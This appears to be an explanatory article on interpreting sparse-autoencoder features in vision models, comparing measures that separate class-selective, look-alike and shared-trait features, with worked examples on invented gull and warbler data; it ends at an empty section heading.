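# Class-selective and look-alike features in sparse autoencoders: how to tell them apart

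## What it means for a feature to pick out a class or a set of look-alikes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rebuilds each vector of activity from a long list of numbers, only a few of which are non-zero for any given input. Each entry in the list is a feature (some papers say "latent"), and a feature fires on an image when its value for that image is above zero. To find out what a feature of a vision model responds to, people usually look at the images in a set that have the highest values for that feature.

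Suppose the top images for one feature all show herring gulls. The labels "herring gull" and "gull" both fit, and so might "grey wing with a dark tip", a pattern that some terns also have. Even if all three labels fit these images, they differ in which other images they cover.

### How a sparse autoencoder arrives at its features

The input to an SAE is an activation vector $x$: the numbers that one layer of the larger model produces for an image, or for one patch of an image. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form, which has two steps:

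$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder, which computes one number per feature and uses the ReLU function to turn every negative number into zero. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), and the decoder adds up the directions of the features that fired, each multiplied by that feature's value. The list of features is much longer than the input. For CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with their captions, Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features, or 32 for every number in the input.

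Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the feature values multiplied by $\lambda$, so every active feature adds to the loss. A known side effect is that the penalty lowers all the active values. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, checked this on language models. They kept the decoder and the choice of active features fixed, searched for the values that would reconstruct best, and found that these were higher on average than the ones the L1-trained SAE had produced. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) concludes that reported activation strengths systematically understate how present a feature is. The penalty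 can push a weak response to a neighbouring class all the way to zero.

The main alternative is the TopK rule, which Gao and colleagues recommend. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. This avoids the shrinkage, but a feature can be zero on an image even though its value before the cut was positive, because $k$ other features had larger values.

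Neither loss contains a class label, so nothing in the training favours a feature for herring gulls over one for gulls in general or one for birds in flight. A small calculation with made-up numbers illustrates what the loss does favour. Suppose the gull pictures show two species in two poses, flying and perched, with all four combinations equally common. Relative to the dataset average, each gull picture's activation vector is $g \pm p \pm s$, where $g$ is what all gull pictures have in common, $p$ is the pose and $s$ is the species. The three vectors are at right angles, with squared lengths of 100, 4 and 1. Only one feature may fire per image.

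| Features available for gulls | Squared error left per image |
|---|---|
| One, for all gulls | 5 |
| Two, one per species | 4 |
| Two, one per pose | 1 |
| Four, one per species and pose | 0 |

With room for only two gull features, the best choice is one for flying gulls and one for perched gulls, neither of which separates the species. With room for four, each feature is specific to one species but doesn't fire on half of that species' pictures. Real SAEs let many features fire at once, so the species difference can also have its own feature if that reduces error enough. This depends on how large and how common the difference is, and on how many features there is room for.

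There is some experimental evidence that the features that serve reconstruction differ from those that serve classification. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on CLIP activations without labels, then amplified whichever features were active on a test image. On a set of 200 bird species, this raised the accuracy of one CLIP model from 51.76% to 52.69%. A second version, which used the true labels of similar images to choose which features to strengthen, reached 58.84%. They call the difference a "reconstruction-vs-task saliency gap". However, a retrieval baseline that also had the true labels of the similar images reached 58.32%, and the second version reached only 52.81% when it used CLIP's own guesses instead of the true labels. Most of the gain on birds may therefore come from the labels and not from a better choice of features, so the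 argument from the loss function is stronger support than these results.

### Three readings of the same gallery

Here, a group is a set of classes that look alike, such as the gull species. The seabird feature could be any of the following.

- A **class-selective feature** fires on one class and not on the other classes of its group. If the seabird feature is selective for herring gulls, it should stay silent on the species that looks most like a herring gull.
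- A **look-alike feature** fires on similar images across several classes of a group without separating those classes. It should fire on the most similar species about as often and as strongly as on herring gulls, and stay silent on crows.
- A **shared-trait feature** fires on a part, colour or pattern that occurs in some classes of several groups. What it does on the most similar species depends on whether that species has the trait. It should also fire on birds that are not gulls at all, provided they have it.

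The readings differ most sharply on the nearest other class, so that is the natural place to test them, but one neighbour isn't always enough. Stevens and colleagues selected the wing of a blue jay in a photograph and found an SAE feature there that fired on similar colouring across the dataset, so they named it "blue feathers". When they suppressed it, the classifier's answer changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. If someone had compared the feature's values on only those two species, it would presumably have fired on the jays and not on the nutcrackers, and they would have mistaken it for a blue jay feature. They would have needed other blue birds to discover the mistake. The comparison therefore needs the closest classes inside the group and also some classes outside it that share the suspected trait.

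Most features will not fit any of the three readings exactly. A feature might fire on nine tenths of the herring gulls and a fifth of the next species. Describing such a feature requires a measure of how well it separates the two species, as well as a definition.

### Classes that differ less than their own pictures do

Most of this is easy when the classes are as different as birds, fruit and dogs. It is harder with fine-grained classes, which are kinds within one familiar category, such as species of bird or models of car. Wei, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning*, describe these classes as varying little from one to the next but a lot within each, the reverse of ordinary object recognition. Their illustration shows four species of tern, one per row. The birds within a row differ in pose, scale and rotation, yet the rows look much alike. ImageNet,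 a widely used collection of labelled photographs, also has fine-grained classes, including many dog breeds and bird species.

The standard test case is CUB-200-2011, the source of the 200 bird species above. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues) describes its 11,788 photographs and organises the species by order, family and genus, which can serve as ready-made groups. It notes that some pairs of species, for example among sparrows, are nearly impossible to tell apart by eye, even for expert bird watchers. Lighting, background and pose also vary a great deal within each species, as a bird may be flying, swimming or sitting half hidden behind a branch. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) reports 41 to 60 images per class and notes that many species differ only in a detail of plumage or the shape of the bill. Each image is also labelled with 312 yes-or-no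 attributes, such as a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak, and most of them concern the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part. Researchers can therefore check a suspected shared trait against these labels as well as by eye.

FGVC-Aircraft poses the same problem with rigid objects. In *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft*, Maji, Rahtu and colleagues (2013) collected 10,000 photographs of 100 aircraft variants and sorted the variants into 70 families and 30 manufacturers. The variants in the Boeing 737 family, which runs from the 737-200 to the 737-900, differ mostly in length. Length is hard to judge from a single photograph, and Maji and colleagues suggest that counting the windows may be the best method. Paint is often the most conspicuous thing about an airliner in a picture, but it doesn't identify the variant, because many airlines fly the same model in their own colours.

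Their baseline classifier predates the neural networks that people now train SAEs on, but it gives a rough idea of which aircraft have look-alikes. It recognised 94.1% of the Eurofighter Typhoons and 6.1% of the 737-300s. A feature needs only to detect an unusual shape to pick out the Typhoon, but to pick out the 737-300 it has to respond to a small difference in length and ignore livery, viewpoint and background. In the calculation above, $s$ is tiny and $p$ is large for the 737-300 feature. A feature for "twin-engined airliner from the side" would be much more efficient for the SAE.

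### What a gallery of top images leaves out

A feature's label is a claim about its whole ranking of images, but its gallery shows only the top of that ranking and leaves out two kinds of image.

First, the gallery doesn't show which images of the class the feature fails to fire on. If a species has 60 pictures in the dataset and the gallery holds nine of them, the feature may fire on all of the other 51 or on none. A feature that fires only on herring gulls in flight would give a gallery made up entirely of herring gulls, but it would miss every perched one.

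Second, a gallery of a feature's top images can leave out its weaker firings on other classes. Suppose nine close-up portraits of herring gulls drive a feature to a value of 4, while every other gull picture, whatever the species, gets a value between 1 and 3. Herring gulls fill all nine places in the gallery, but the feature's value on an ordinary photograph of a gull may carry no information about the gull's species.

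The choice of images also matters, because a gallery can only contain what the dataset contains. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documents this for BERT, a language model. The sentences that most activated a unit often shared a clear pattern within one dataset but a different pattern in another. For example, the top sentences for unit 221 in a set drawn from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, the theme being examined. Similarly, if an image dataset had only one species of gull, every gull feature would look like a feature for that species.

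*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) adds that one could deliberately build a network in which a unit's top natural images don't correspond to what the unit usually selects for. Top images therefore can't guarantee what a unit usually selects for, though this doesn't tell us how often the mismatch occurs in ordinary networks. A warning from Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, is probably more relevant to everyday work. They object that people who inspect top images assume, usually without checking, that these represent the unit's behaviour as a whole. Visual inspection also invites cherry-picking, and they compare it to a Rorschach test, in which researchers see what they expect to see. For example, someone who knows that the dataset has a herring gull class is more likely to see a row of grey and white birds as herring gulls.

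A gallery of a feature's top images is more useful for refuting a label than for establishing one. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without text, that fired on the pictures of Brazil they had chosen. Its top images in ImageNet were lamps, so they dropped the idea that it reliably detects Brazilian symbols. A feature they found in CLIP is a more convincing candidate because it fired on Rio de Janeiro and the Brazilian flag but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. A few hand-picked pictures are weak evidence, but the comparison is useful because a broader "South America" feature ought to have fired on all four.

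### A broad feature with a narrow label

A look-alike feature is not a failure of the SAE, since a concept like "gull" is useful to a model that has to recognise gulls. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, looked for features of this breadth and counted them as a success. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes on which it fires and found the smallest category containing them all in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns as a tree of kinds. They then computed the share of that category's ImageNet classes that the feature covers. At layer 36 of DINOv2's 40 layers, 90 features that fired on more than one class covered their category completely, including features for whales, warships, and sharks and rays.

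Such features are rare. Across all layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features, or about one in a thousand, had a coverage above 0.99, though this was still more than the 6 among the same number of random vectors and none among the model's own 61,440 units. The score also measures only whether a feature fires on a class, not how strongly. A whale feature with full coverage could fire far more strongly on orcas than on grey whales, so full coverage alone doesn't make it a look-alike feature.

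The error arises when the feature is labeled. Gao and colleagues treat an explanation of a feature as a prediction of when it fires. They want the explanation to have both precision, so that the feature fires where predicted, and recall, so that the explanation covers the cases in which the feature fires. If a feature fires on all gulls, the label "herring gull" has good precision but poor recall. The label "gull" has good recall but poor precision for a feature that fires only on herring gulls.

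Their example is of the second sort. A language model feature fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and the explanation "stop" still scored highly because the scoring method used at the time depended mostly on recall. They expect this failure to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. If the same holds for images, a label like "gull" is more likely to be too broad in a large SAE, and a label like "herring gull" is more likely to be too narrow in a small one.

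## The measures, computed on three invented features

Researchers have proposed many measures of how a feature behaves across classes, and some of them rank the same features in opposite orders. This is easiest to see by computing them all on one example. The species, images and firing counts in the example here are invented so that each feature fits one of the three readings.

The dataset has four gull species and four warbler species, with 100 images of each. Gulls form one group and warblers the other. The table shows how many images of each species each feature fires on. All firings are equally strong unless stated otherwise.

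| | Gull A | Gulls B, C, D (each) | Warbler A | Warblers B, C, D (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (class-selective) | 90 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 (look-alike) | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 3 (shared-trait) | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

All three features behave identically on gull A, so only the other species can tell them apart.

### Counting the classes among the images that fire

The simplest measures look only at images on which the feature fires. The top-class fraction takes the $N$ images with the highest values, counts how many belong to the commonest class among them, and divides by $N$:

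$$T_N = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, use the top 60 images and call the result "precision". Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses the top 50 patches. The network in that study divides each photograph into 49 patches, so the top 50 could come from just two photographs. A top-class fraction of 1.0 over patches may therefore rest on much less evidence than the same fraction over images.

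The measure also depends heavily on $N$. Suppose feature 2 fires twice as strongly on ten close-up portraits of gull A as on everything else. With $N = 10$ the top-class fraction is 1.0, but with $N = 60$ it drops to about 0.36, if the other 50 images are picked at random from those on which the feature fires equally strongly.

Class purity avoids the choice of $N$ by counting every image on which the feature fires. If $k_c$ is the number of firings on class $c$, then

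$$\text{purity} = \frac{\max_c k_c}{\sum_c k_c}$$

Feature 1 fires on 105 images, 90 of them of gull A, so its purity is 90/105, or 0.86. Feature 2 has a purity of 90/360, or 0.25, and feature 3 has a purity of 90/180, or 0.50. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) uses this measure and a weighted version, in which each image counts in proportion to the feature's value on it. The two agree here because every firing has the same value. In real data, the weighted version shows whether the strongest responses are purer than the rest.

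Class entropy uses the whole spread of classes and not only the commonest one. With $p_c = k_c / \sum k$ as the share of firings on class $c$,

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy is 0.82 bits for feature 1, 2 bits for feature 2 and 1 bit for feature 3. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of classes, which is 1.8, 4 and 2 respectively. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) applies the idea to ImageNet, with label shares based on activation values instead of counts.

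Entropies from different papers are not always on the same scale. One of Sharma's features has a top-class fraction of 0.36 and an entropy of 0.461. When no class has more than 36% of the patches, the entropy is at least about 1.6 bits, so Sharma's entropies must be rescaled, probably by dividing them by the largest possible entropy. Dividing the entropies of the three invented features by 3 bits, the maximum for eight classes, would give 0.27, 0.67 and 0.33.

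Purity and entropy order the features sensibly, but neither uses any information about which classes look alike. A fourth feature that fires on 90 images of gull A, 90 of gull B and nothing else would have a purity of 0.50 and an entropy of 1 bit. Feature 3 has the same values, even though it responds to a gull and a warbler rather than to two similar gulls. Both measures also ignore images on which the feature does not fire, so a feature that fires on only one photograph of gull A has perfect purity and zero entropy.

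### The class selectivity index

The class selectivity index compares averages over whole classes, so silent images do count. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience for the units of image networks:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean activation on the class with the highest mean, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all other classes. The index runs from 0, when all classes have the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit. This range assumes that activations are never negative, which holds for SAE features after a ReLU.

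With equally strong firings, the firing rate can stand in for the mean activation. Feature 1 fires on 90% of gull A and on 15 of the 700 other images, or 2.1%:

$$\frac{0.9 - 0.0214}{0.9 + 0.0214} = 0.95$$

Feature 2 fires on 270 of the 700 other images and scores 0.40. Feature 3 fires on 90 of them and scores 0.75. The fourth feature also scores 0.75 because the formula pools all the other classes, so it doesn't matter whether the second class is a gull or a warbler.

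A feature that misses most of its class can still get a perfect score, even though silent images enter the averages. Gale and colleagues generated data for a unit that fires on one image out of a large class and got an index of 1.0, the same as for a unit that fires strongly on every image of the class and on no others. They also constructed a unit that was highly active on all classes but slightly more so on one, so that all its strongest images came from that class. Its index was only 0.06. In AlexNet, a real network, they found that units often had almost the same index for their second-best class as for their best. Feature 3 likewise scores 0.75 for both gull A and warbler A, so a report of only the highest value would leave out the warbler.

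A second measure has the same name but a different formula. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) takes the $N$ strongest images for a unit, weights each class by its share of the activation, and counts the smallest number of classes $M$ that together reach a fixed share of the total. The index is $(N-M)/(N-1)$. With 100 images, a share of 0.8 (chosen for this example), and classes in the same proportions among the top images as among all firings, $M$ is 1, 4 and 2 for the three features, which gives indices of 1.00, 0.97 and 0.99. A feature that responds equally to four species scores 0.97 because the scale allows for up to 100 classes. "Class selectivity" scores from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

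### Treating the feature as a classifier

Another approach is to treat each feature as a detector for one class and count its errors. If gull A is the class to detect, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{gull A images that fire}}{\text{all images that fire}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gull A images that fire}}{\text{all gull A images}}$$

Recall is 0.90 for all three features. Precision equals the purity values from before (0.86, 0.25 and 0.50) because no class has more firings than gull A. Recall does help detect the feature that fires on a single photograph, because its recall would be 0.01.

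Precision and recall swap names if the label is treated as the prediction and the firing as the truth, as Gao and colleagues do. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, follow the same convention, so their "recall" is precision here. They point out that showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a label fits measures only this quantity. The method is popular partly because nobody has to label the images on which the unit doesn't fire.

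The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. It is 0.88 for feature 1, 0.39 for feature 2 and 0.64 for feature 3.

Precision and recall require a cut-off between firing and not firing, whereas the AUC (area under the curve) uses the full range of values. Pick one image of gull A and one image of another class at random. The AUC is the chance that the feature is more active on the gull A image, with ties counting half:

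$$\text{AUC} = P(a_{\text{A}} > a_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(a_{\text{A}} = a_{\text{other}})$$

A feature that doesn't distinguish the two sets gets 0.5. When all firings are equally strong, the formula reduces to

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(t - f)$$

where $t$ is the firing rate on gull A and $f$ the firing rate on the images it is compared with. The difference $t - f$ is what Gale and colleagues call informedness. Against all seven other species, the AUC is 0.94 for feature 1, 0.76 for feature 2 and 0.89 for feature 3.

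The within-group AUC compares gull A only with the other three gulls. For feature 1, $f$ is 15/300, so the AUC is 0.925. For feature 2, $t$ and $f$ are both 0.9, so the AUC is 0.50. For feature 3, the AUC is 0.95 because this feature never fires on the other gulls. The within-group AUC for gull A clearly identifies the look-alike feature but can't separate the class-selective feature from the shared-trait one. Separating those two requires the same test among the warblers, where feature 3 has an AUC of 0.95 for warbler A and feature 1 has an AUC of 0.50 for every warbler.

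Firing counts ignore how strongly a feature fires. If feature 2 had a value of 2 on its gull A images and 1 on those of the other gulls, its purity would remain 0.25, but its within-group AUC would rise to 0.905. Such a feature fires on all gulls but more strongly on one species, so neither "gull A" nor "gull" describes it well. Only a measure that uses the values will reveal this.

### What 192 unrelated classes do to the scores

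Real datasets have many more than eight classes. CUB has 200, most of which are nothing like gulls. Suppose we add 192 unrelated classes of 100 images each to the example, and none of the features fires on them. This changes some of the scores, even though the features behave the same way on gulls and warblers as before.

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index, 8 classes | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
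| Class selectivity index, 200 classes | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AUC for gull A against all, 8 classes | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| AUC for gull A against all, 200 classes | 0.950 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Precision for gull A, 8 or 200 classes | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Within-group AUC for gull A, 8 or 200 classes | 0.925 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

Feature 2's index jumps from 0.40 to 0.97, although it still can't separate gull A from any other gull. The 270 firings on other gulls used to be spread over 700 images and are now spread over 19,900, so their average is close to zero. For a feature that fires at the same rate on $g$ of $C$ equally large classes and on nothing else, the index is

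$$\frac{C - g}{C + g - 2}$$

This approaches 1 as $C$ grows, whatever $g$ is. With 127 classes, a feature that responds equally to four species has the same index as feature 1 has with eight classes.

The AUC against all classes rises for the same reason. Nearly any gull feature is inactive on images of unrelated classes, so these images add correct answers without testing whether the feature can distinguish similar gulls. They inflate every one-against-all score that averages over the negatives, including accuracy, which is 98.6% for feature 2 as a detector of gull A. They don't inflate precision or the F1 score, because neither formula includes true negatives.

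Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested 18 measures on units of vision and language models. In their missing labels test, they removed a random half of the labels for the concept that best described a unit and checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "gull A" for feature 2. The AUC as defined here, which they list as "inverse AUC", fell by that much for only 52.81% of units, compared with 93.68% for the F1 score. They traced the weakness to rare firing, using calculations for idealised units. The AUC always detected the missing labels when a unit fired on 1% of inputs or more, but never did at 0.1%. They mention that such rare firing is likely in SAEs.

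With 200 classes, feature 2 has an AUC of 0.950 for the label "gull" and 0.943 for the label "gull A", so the correct label is better by only 0.007. With eight classes, the difference was 0.19.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures on units with a known function, mostly in the final layer, and the correlation between a feature's values and the class label did best. Easy negatives still affect this correlation, though less than they affect the AUC. When the number of classes increases from eight to 200, the correlation between feature 2 and gull A rises from 0.34 to 0.47, while feature 1's rises from 0.86 to 0.88.

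Precision doesn't remove the need for groups, for two reasons. First, it can't show where the false alarms are, so the feature for gulls A and B and the feature for gull A and warbler A both get 0.50. Second, features in real SAEs usually fire on some unrelated images. If feature 1 also fired on just 1% of the 19,200 added images (192 images), its precision would fall from 0.86 to 0.30, while its within-group AUC would still be 0.925. Low precision in a large dataset may therefore mean either that the feature fires on similar species too, or that it fires occasionally on images of all kinds.

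### Dividing the information between group and class

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a feature $F$ and the class $C$,

$$I(F; C) = H(F) - H(F \mid C)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the feature fires on a random image, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the class is known. For a feature that fires with probability $p$, the uncertainty is

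$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

Morcos and colleagues used mutual information alongside their selectivity index because the index misses units that carry a little information about many classes. The two measures can move in opposite directions. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Units in the networks with batch normalisation had a lower selectivity index but higher mutual information.

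In the eight-class example, feature 1 provides 0.395 bits of information about the class, feature 2 provides 0.758 and feature 3 provides 0.652. Feature 2, the look-alike feature, ranks highest although it doesn't tell any two gulls apart, and feature 1, the class-selective one, ranks lowest. A feature that either fires or doesn't can provide at most one bit, which requires firing on half of the images. Feature 2 is an excellent detector of gulls and fires on 45% of the images, while feature 1 fires on only 13%.

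The total is more useful when divided into two parts. Every class belongs to exactly one group, so knowing the class means knowing the group $G$, and $H(F \mid C)$ is the same as $H(F \mid C, G)$. Subtracting and adding $H(F \mid G)$ gives

$$I(F;C) = \big[H(F) - H(F \mid G)\big] + \big[H(F \mid G) - H(F \mid C, G)\big]$$

The first bracket is the information about the group, and the second is the information about the class once the group is known. This is the chain rule:

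$$I(F; C) = I(F; G) + I(F; C \mid G)$$

Feature 1 fires on 105 of 800 images, so $H(F) = h(0.131) = 0.561$ bits. It fires on 105 of 400 gulls and no warblers, so knowing the group leaves an average of $\tfrac{1}{2}h(0.2625) = 0.415$ bits of uncertainty. Knowing the species leaves $\tfrac{1}{8}[h(0.9) + 3h(0.05)] = 0.166$ bits. The two parts are the differences between successive values.

| | Information about the group | Information about the class within the group | Total |
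|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.146 | 0.249 | 0.395 |
| Feature 2 | 0.758 | 0 | 0.758 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0.652 | 0.652 |

All of feature 2's information is about the group. Feature 3 has none about the group, because it fires equally often on gulls and warblers, but within each group it picks out one species. The fourth feature, for gulls A and B, has the same total information as feature 3, but 0.273 bits are about the group and 0.379 are about the species within the group. Purity, entropy and the selectivity index gave these two features identical scores.

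Neuroscientists have long made a similar division for single neurons. As *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing* recounts, Sugase and colleagues found that neurons in macaques first signalled whether a picture showed a monkey face, a human face or a shape. Information about identity or expression followed on average 51 milliseconds later. The same neuron can carry both kinds of information, and a single total wouldn't show how much of each. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* treats every stimulus as an object plus a transformation of its appearance, and estimates how much information single neurons carry about the object regardless of the transformation. The equivalent for birds would be to separate species from pose.

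The within-group figure is an average over groups, so groups in which the feature does not fire dilute it. Feature 1 provides 0.498 bits among the gulls and none among the warblers, which averages to 0.249. If the 192 added classes form 48 more groups of four, the average drops to 0.010 bits, while the figure for the gulls stays at 0.498. It is therefore better to report the information for each group separately, which also distinguishes feature 1, which is informative in one group, from feature 3, which is informative in two.

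The other complication is that random differences in firing rates between species make the estimate slightly positive even for a perfect look-alike feature, because information can't be negative. With four species, the expected excess is about 0.005 bits for 400 images in total, but about 0.036 bits for 60 images (15 per species). Shuffling the species labels within the group and recomputing the estimate several times gives a suitable baseline.

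### Measuring similarity without labels

The monosemanticity score (MS), which Jacquier and colleagues use as their main measure, doesn't need class labels. A separate image encoder supplies a similarity $s_{ij}$ for every pair of images, and the score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. Normalised by the weights, it is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j s_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j}$$

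When all firings are equally strong, this measure is the plain average similarity over pairs of images on which the feature fires. The assumed similarity is 0.8 for two images of the same species, 0.7 for images of different species in the same group, and 0.2 for images from different groups.

Feature 1 fires on 105 images, which form 5,460 pairs. Of these, 4,035 show the same species and 1,425 show two different gull species, so the score is 0.77. Feature 2 has 64,620 pairs, about a quarter of which show the same species, and scores 0.72. Feature 3 has 16,110 pairs, half of which show a gull and a warbler, and scores 0.50.

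The score therefore clearly separates the shared-trait feature from the other two but hardly distinguishes those two from each other. The gap between features 1 and 2 is 0.49 times the difference between the first two similarities, and that difference is only 0.1 here. It could be even smaller in a fine-grained dataset, because images of one species vary so much. A look-alike feature can even score higher than a class-selective one. If a feature fired only on gulls in flight, of any species, and the average similarity between such pictures was 0.85 under the encoder, its score would be 0.85. Under the assumptions above, no feature that fires on mixed poses of a single species could score above 0.80.

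The low score for feature 3 could also be misleading, because the assumed similarity of 0.2 between a gull and a warbler applies to the whole image. If the shared trait were a small patch of colour, the encoder might give it little weight, and a feature that reliably detects the patch would look incoherent.

### Which classes belong in a group

The within-group measures depend on the choice of groups, and this choice must not depend on the feature being tested. If someone grouped the classes on which feature 3 fires, gull A and warbler A, feature 3's AUC within that group would be 0.50, the value expected of a look-alike feature. Someone who compared gull A with warblers B, C and D would get an AUC of 0.95 for feature 2 and might mistake it for a class-selective feature.

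The results also depend on the size of the groups. If all eight species formed a single group called "birds", all 0.758 bits of feature 2's information would be within-group, and its within-group AUC for gull A would be 0.76. If every species were its own group, no group would contain different classes to tell apart. A group should therefore contain classes that look alike and few others.

Some members of a good group are more alike than others, so the group can still contain easy negatives. The feature for gulls A and B has a within-group AUC of 0.80 for gull A because it does not fire on gulls C and D. Against gull B alone, its AUC is 0.50. Reporting the lowest pairwise AUC alongside the average shows the failure to separate gull A from gull B, even when the other species are easy to separate.

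Taxonomy is the simplest source of groups, and both CUB and the aircraft set come with one. People fixed these categories without reference to any SAE, so anyone can reuse them. However, how closely species are related doesn't always match how similar they look. If a warbler resembled a finch more than it did other warblers, grouping by relatedness would leave out the comparison with the finch, which is the most important one.

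What counts as a class also depends on the level of the labels. Sharma used the 70 aircraft families as classes, so a feature that fires on every variant of the Boeing 737 would be class-selective in that study, but it would be a look-alike feature if the variants were the classes. In the invented example, replacing the eight species with two labels, "gull" and "warbler", would raise feature 2's purity and selectivity index to 1.0 without changing the feature.

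A second option is to group classes that a classifier often mistakes for each other. This measures visual difficulty more directly than taxonomy does, but the result depends on the classifier. If the classifier is the model whose features are being tested, the groups will consist of classes that this model separates badly, so finding few class-selective features would be unsurprising. An accurate classifier also makes few errors. Sharma's reached 92.2% accuracy on a test set of about 1,000 images, which leaves around 78 mistakes across 70 families. The probabilities that the classifier assigns to the wrong classes would provide more data than a count of its mistakes.

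The third option is to average an encoder's vectors over the images of each class and find the nearest other classes. Every class then gets neighbours, however accurate the encoder is. But the encoder may respond to scenery as well as to the birds, so species photographed over water could be listed as neighbours. The encoder should also be different from the model that supplied the SAE's input, for the same reason as with the classifier. B can be the nearest class to A while C is the nearest to B, so neighbours don't always form separate groups. The AUC can use a separate list of neighbours for each class, but the chain rule requires each class to belong to exactly one group.

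Grouping classes by taxonomy tests whether a feature separates related kinds. Grouping them by confusions tests whether it separates kinds that a given model confuses, and grouping them by neighbours tests whether it separates kinds that an encoder represents as similar. A feature that separates gull A from its look-alikes under all three groupings is a much stronger candidate for a class-selective feature than one that does so under only one.

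| Measure | What it needs | Readings it can confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Top-class fraction | Class labels for the top images | All three, if the strongest images come from one class |
| Class purity, class entropy, precision | Class labels for all images that fire | Look-alike and shared-trait features that fire on equally many classes |
| Recall | Labels for one class | All three |
| Class selectivity index, AUC against all classes | Class labels for all images | All three, when most classes are unrelated |
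| Total information about the class | Class labels for all images | All three, as information about the group counts as much as information within it |
| Monosemanticity score | An outside encoder | Class-selective and look-alike |
| Within-group AUC | Class labels and groups | Class-selective and shared-trait, if run in only one group |
| Group and within-group information | Class labels and groups | Class-selective and shared-trait, if averaged over groups |

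## ImageNet network units once described as object detectors

Before anyone applied SAEs to vision models, researchers had much the same argument about units, the neurons and channels of the original network. They disagreed about whether units with galleries full of lamps, buses or butterflies were detectors of those objects.

The description of single network units as object detectors goes back to Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They compared two networks of the same design, one trained to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the other to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they showed online workers the 60 images that activated it most, with the region that activated it highlighted. The workers named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. The researchers accepted a label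 if it fitted more than 75% of a unit's images, and around 60% of the units in each layer met this cut-off. In a late layer of the scene network, 15 units responded to buildings and six to lamps, although the training labels named only scenes.

The workers chose the theme after seeing the images, so they could pick one broad enough to fit the whole gallery. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs. If one of them had a gallery of 60 images, each of a different breed, the answer "dogs" would fit every image, but the top-class fraction would be 1/60. The 75% cut-off therefore doesn't separate look-alike units from class-selective ones.

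Rafegas and colleagues used ImageNet's labels instead of the workers' themes. For each unit of VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and counted every class that appeared among them. In the third layer, about 5% of the units were fairly selective by their index. In the fifth layer, more than half scored above 0.6, which corresponds to about 40 classes or fewer, and one in five units had fewer than 20 classes.

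Rafegas and colleagues consider 40 classes out of 1,000 very selective, but those 40 classes could all be breeds of dog. A unit whose 100 images come from 40 breeds scores 0.61 on their index, and so does a unit with 61 images of one breed and one image from each of 39 other classes. They also drew a cloud of WordNet categories for each unit and suggest that these clouds could reveal units for a general concept that several classes share, which the index alone doesn't show.

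### Removing the selective units

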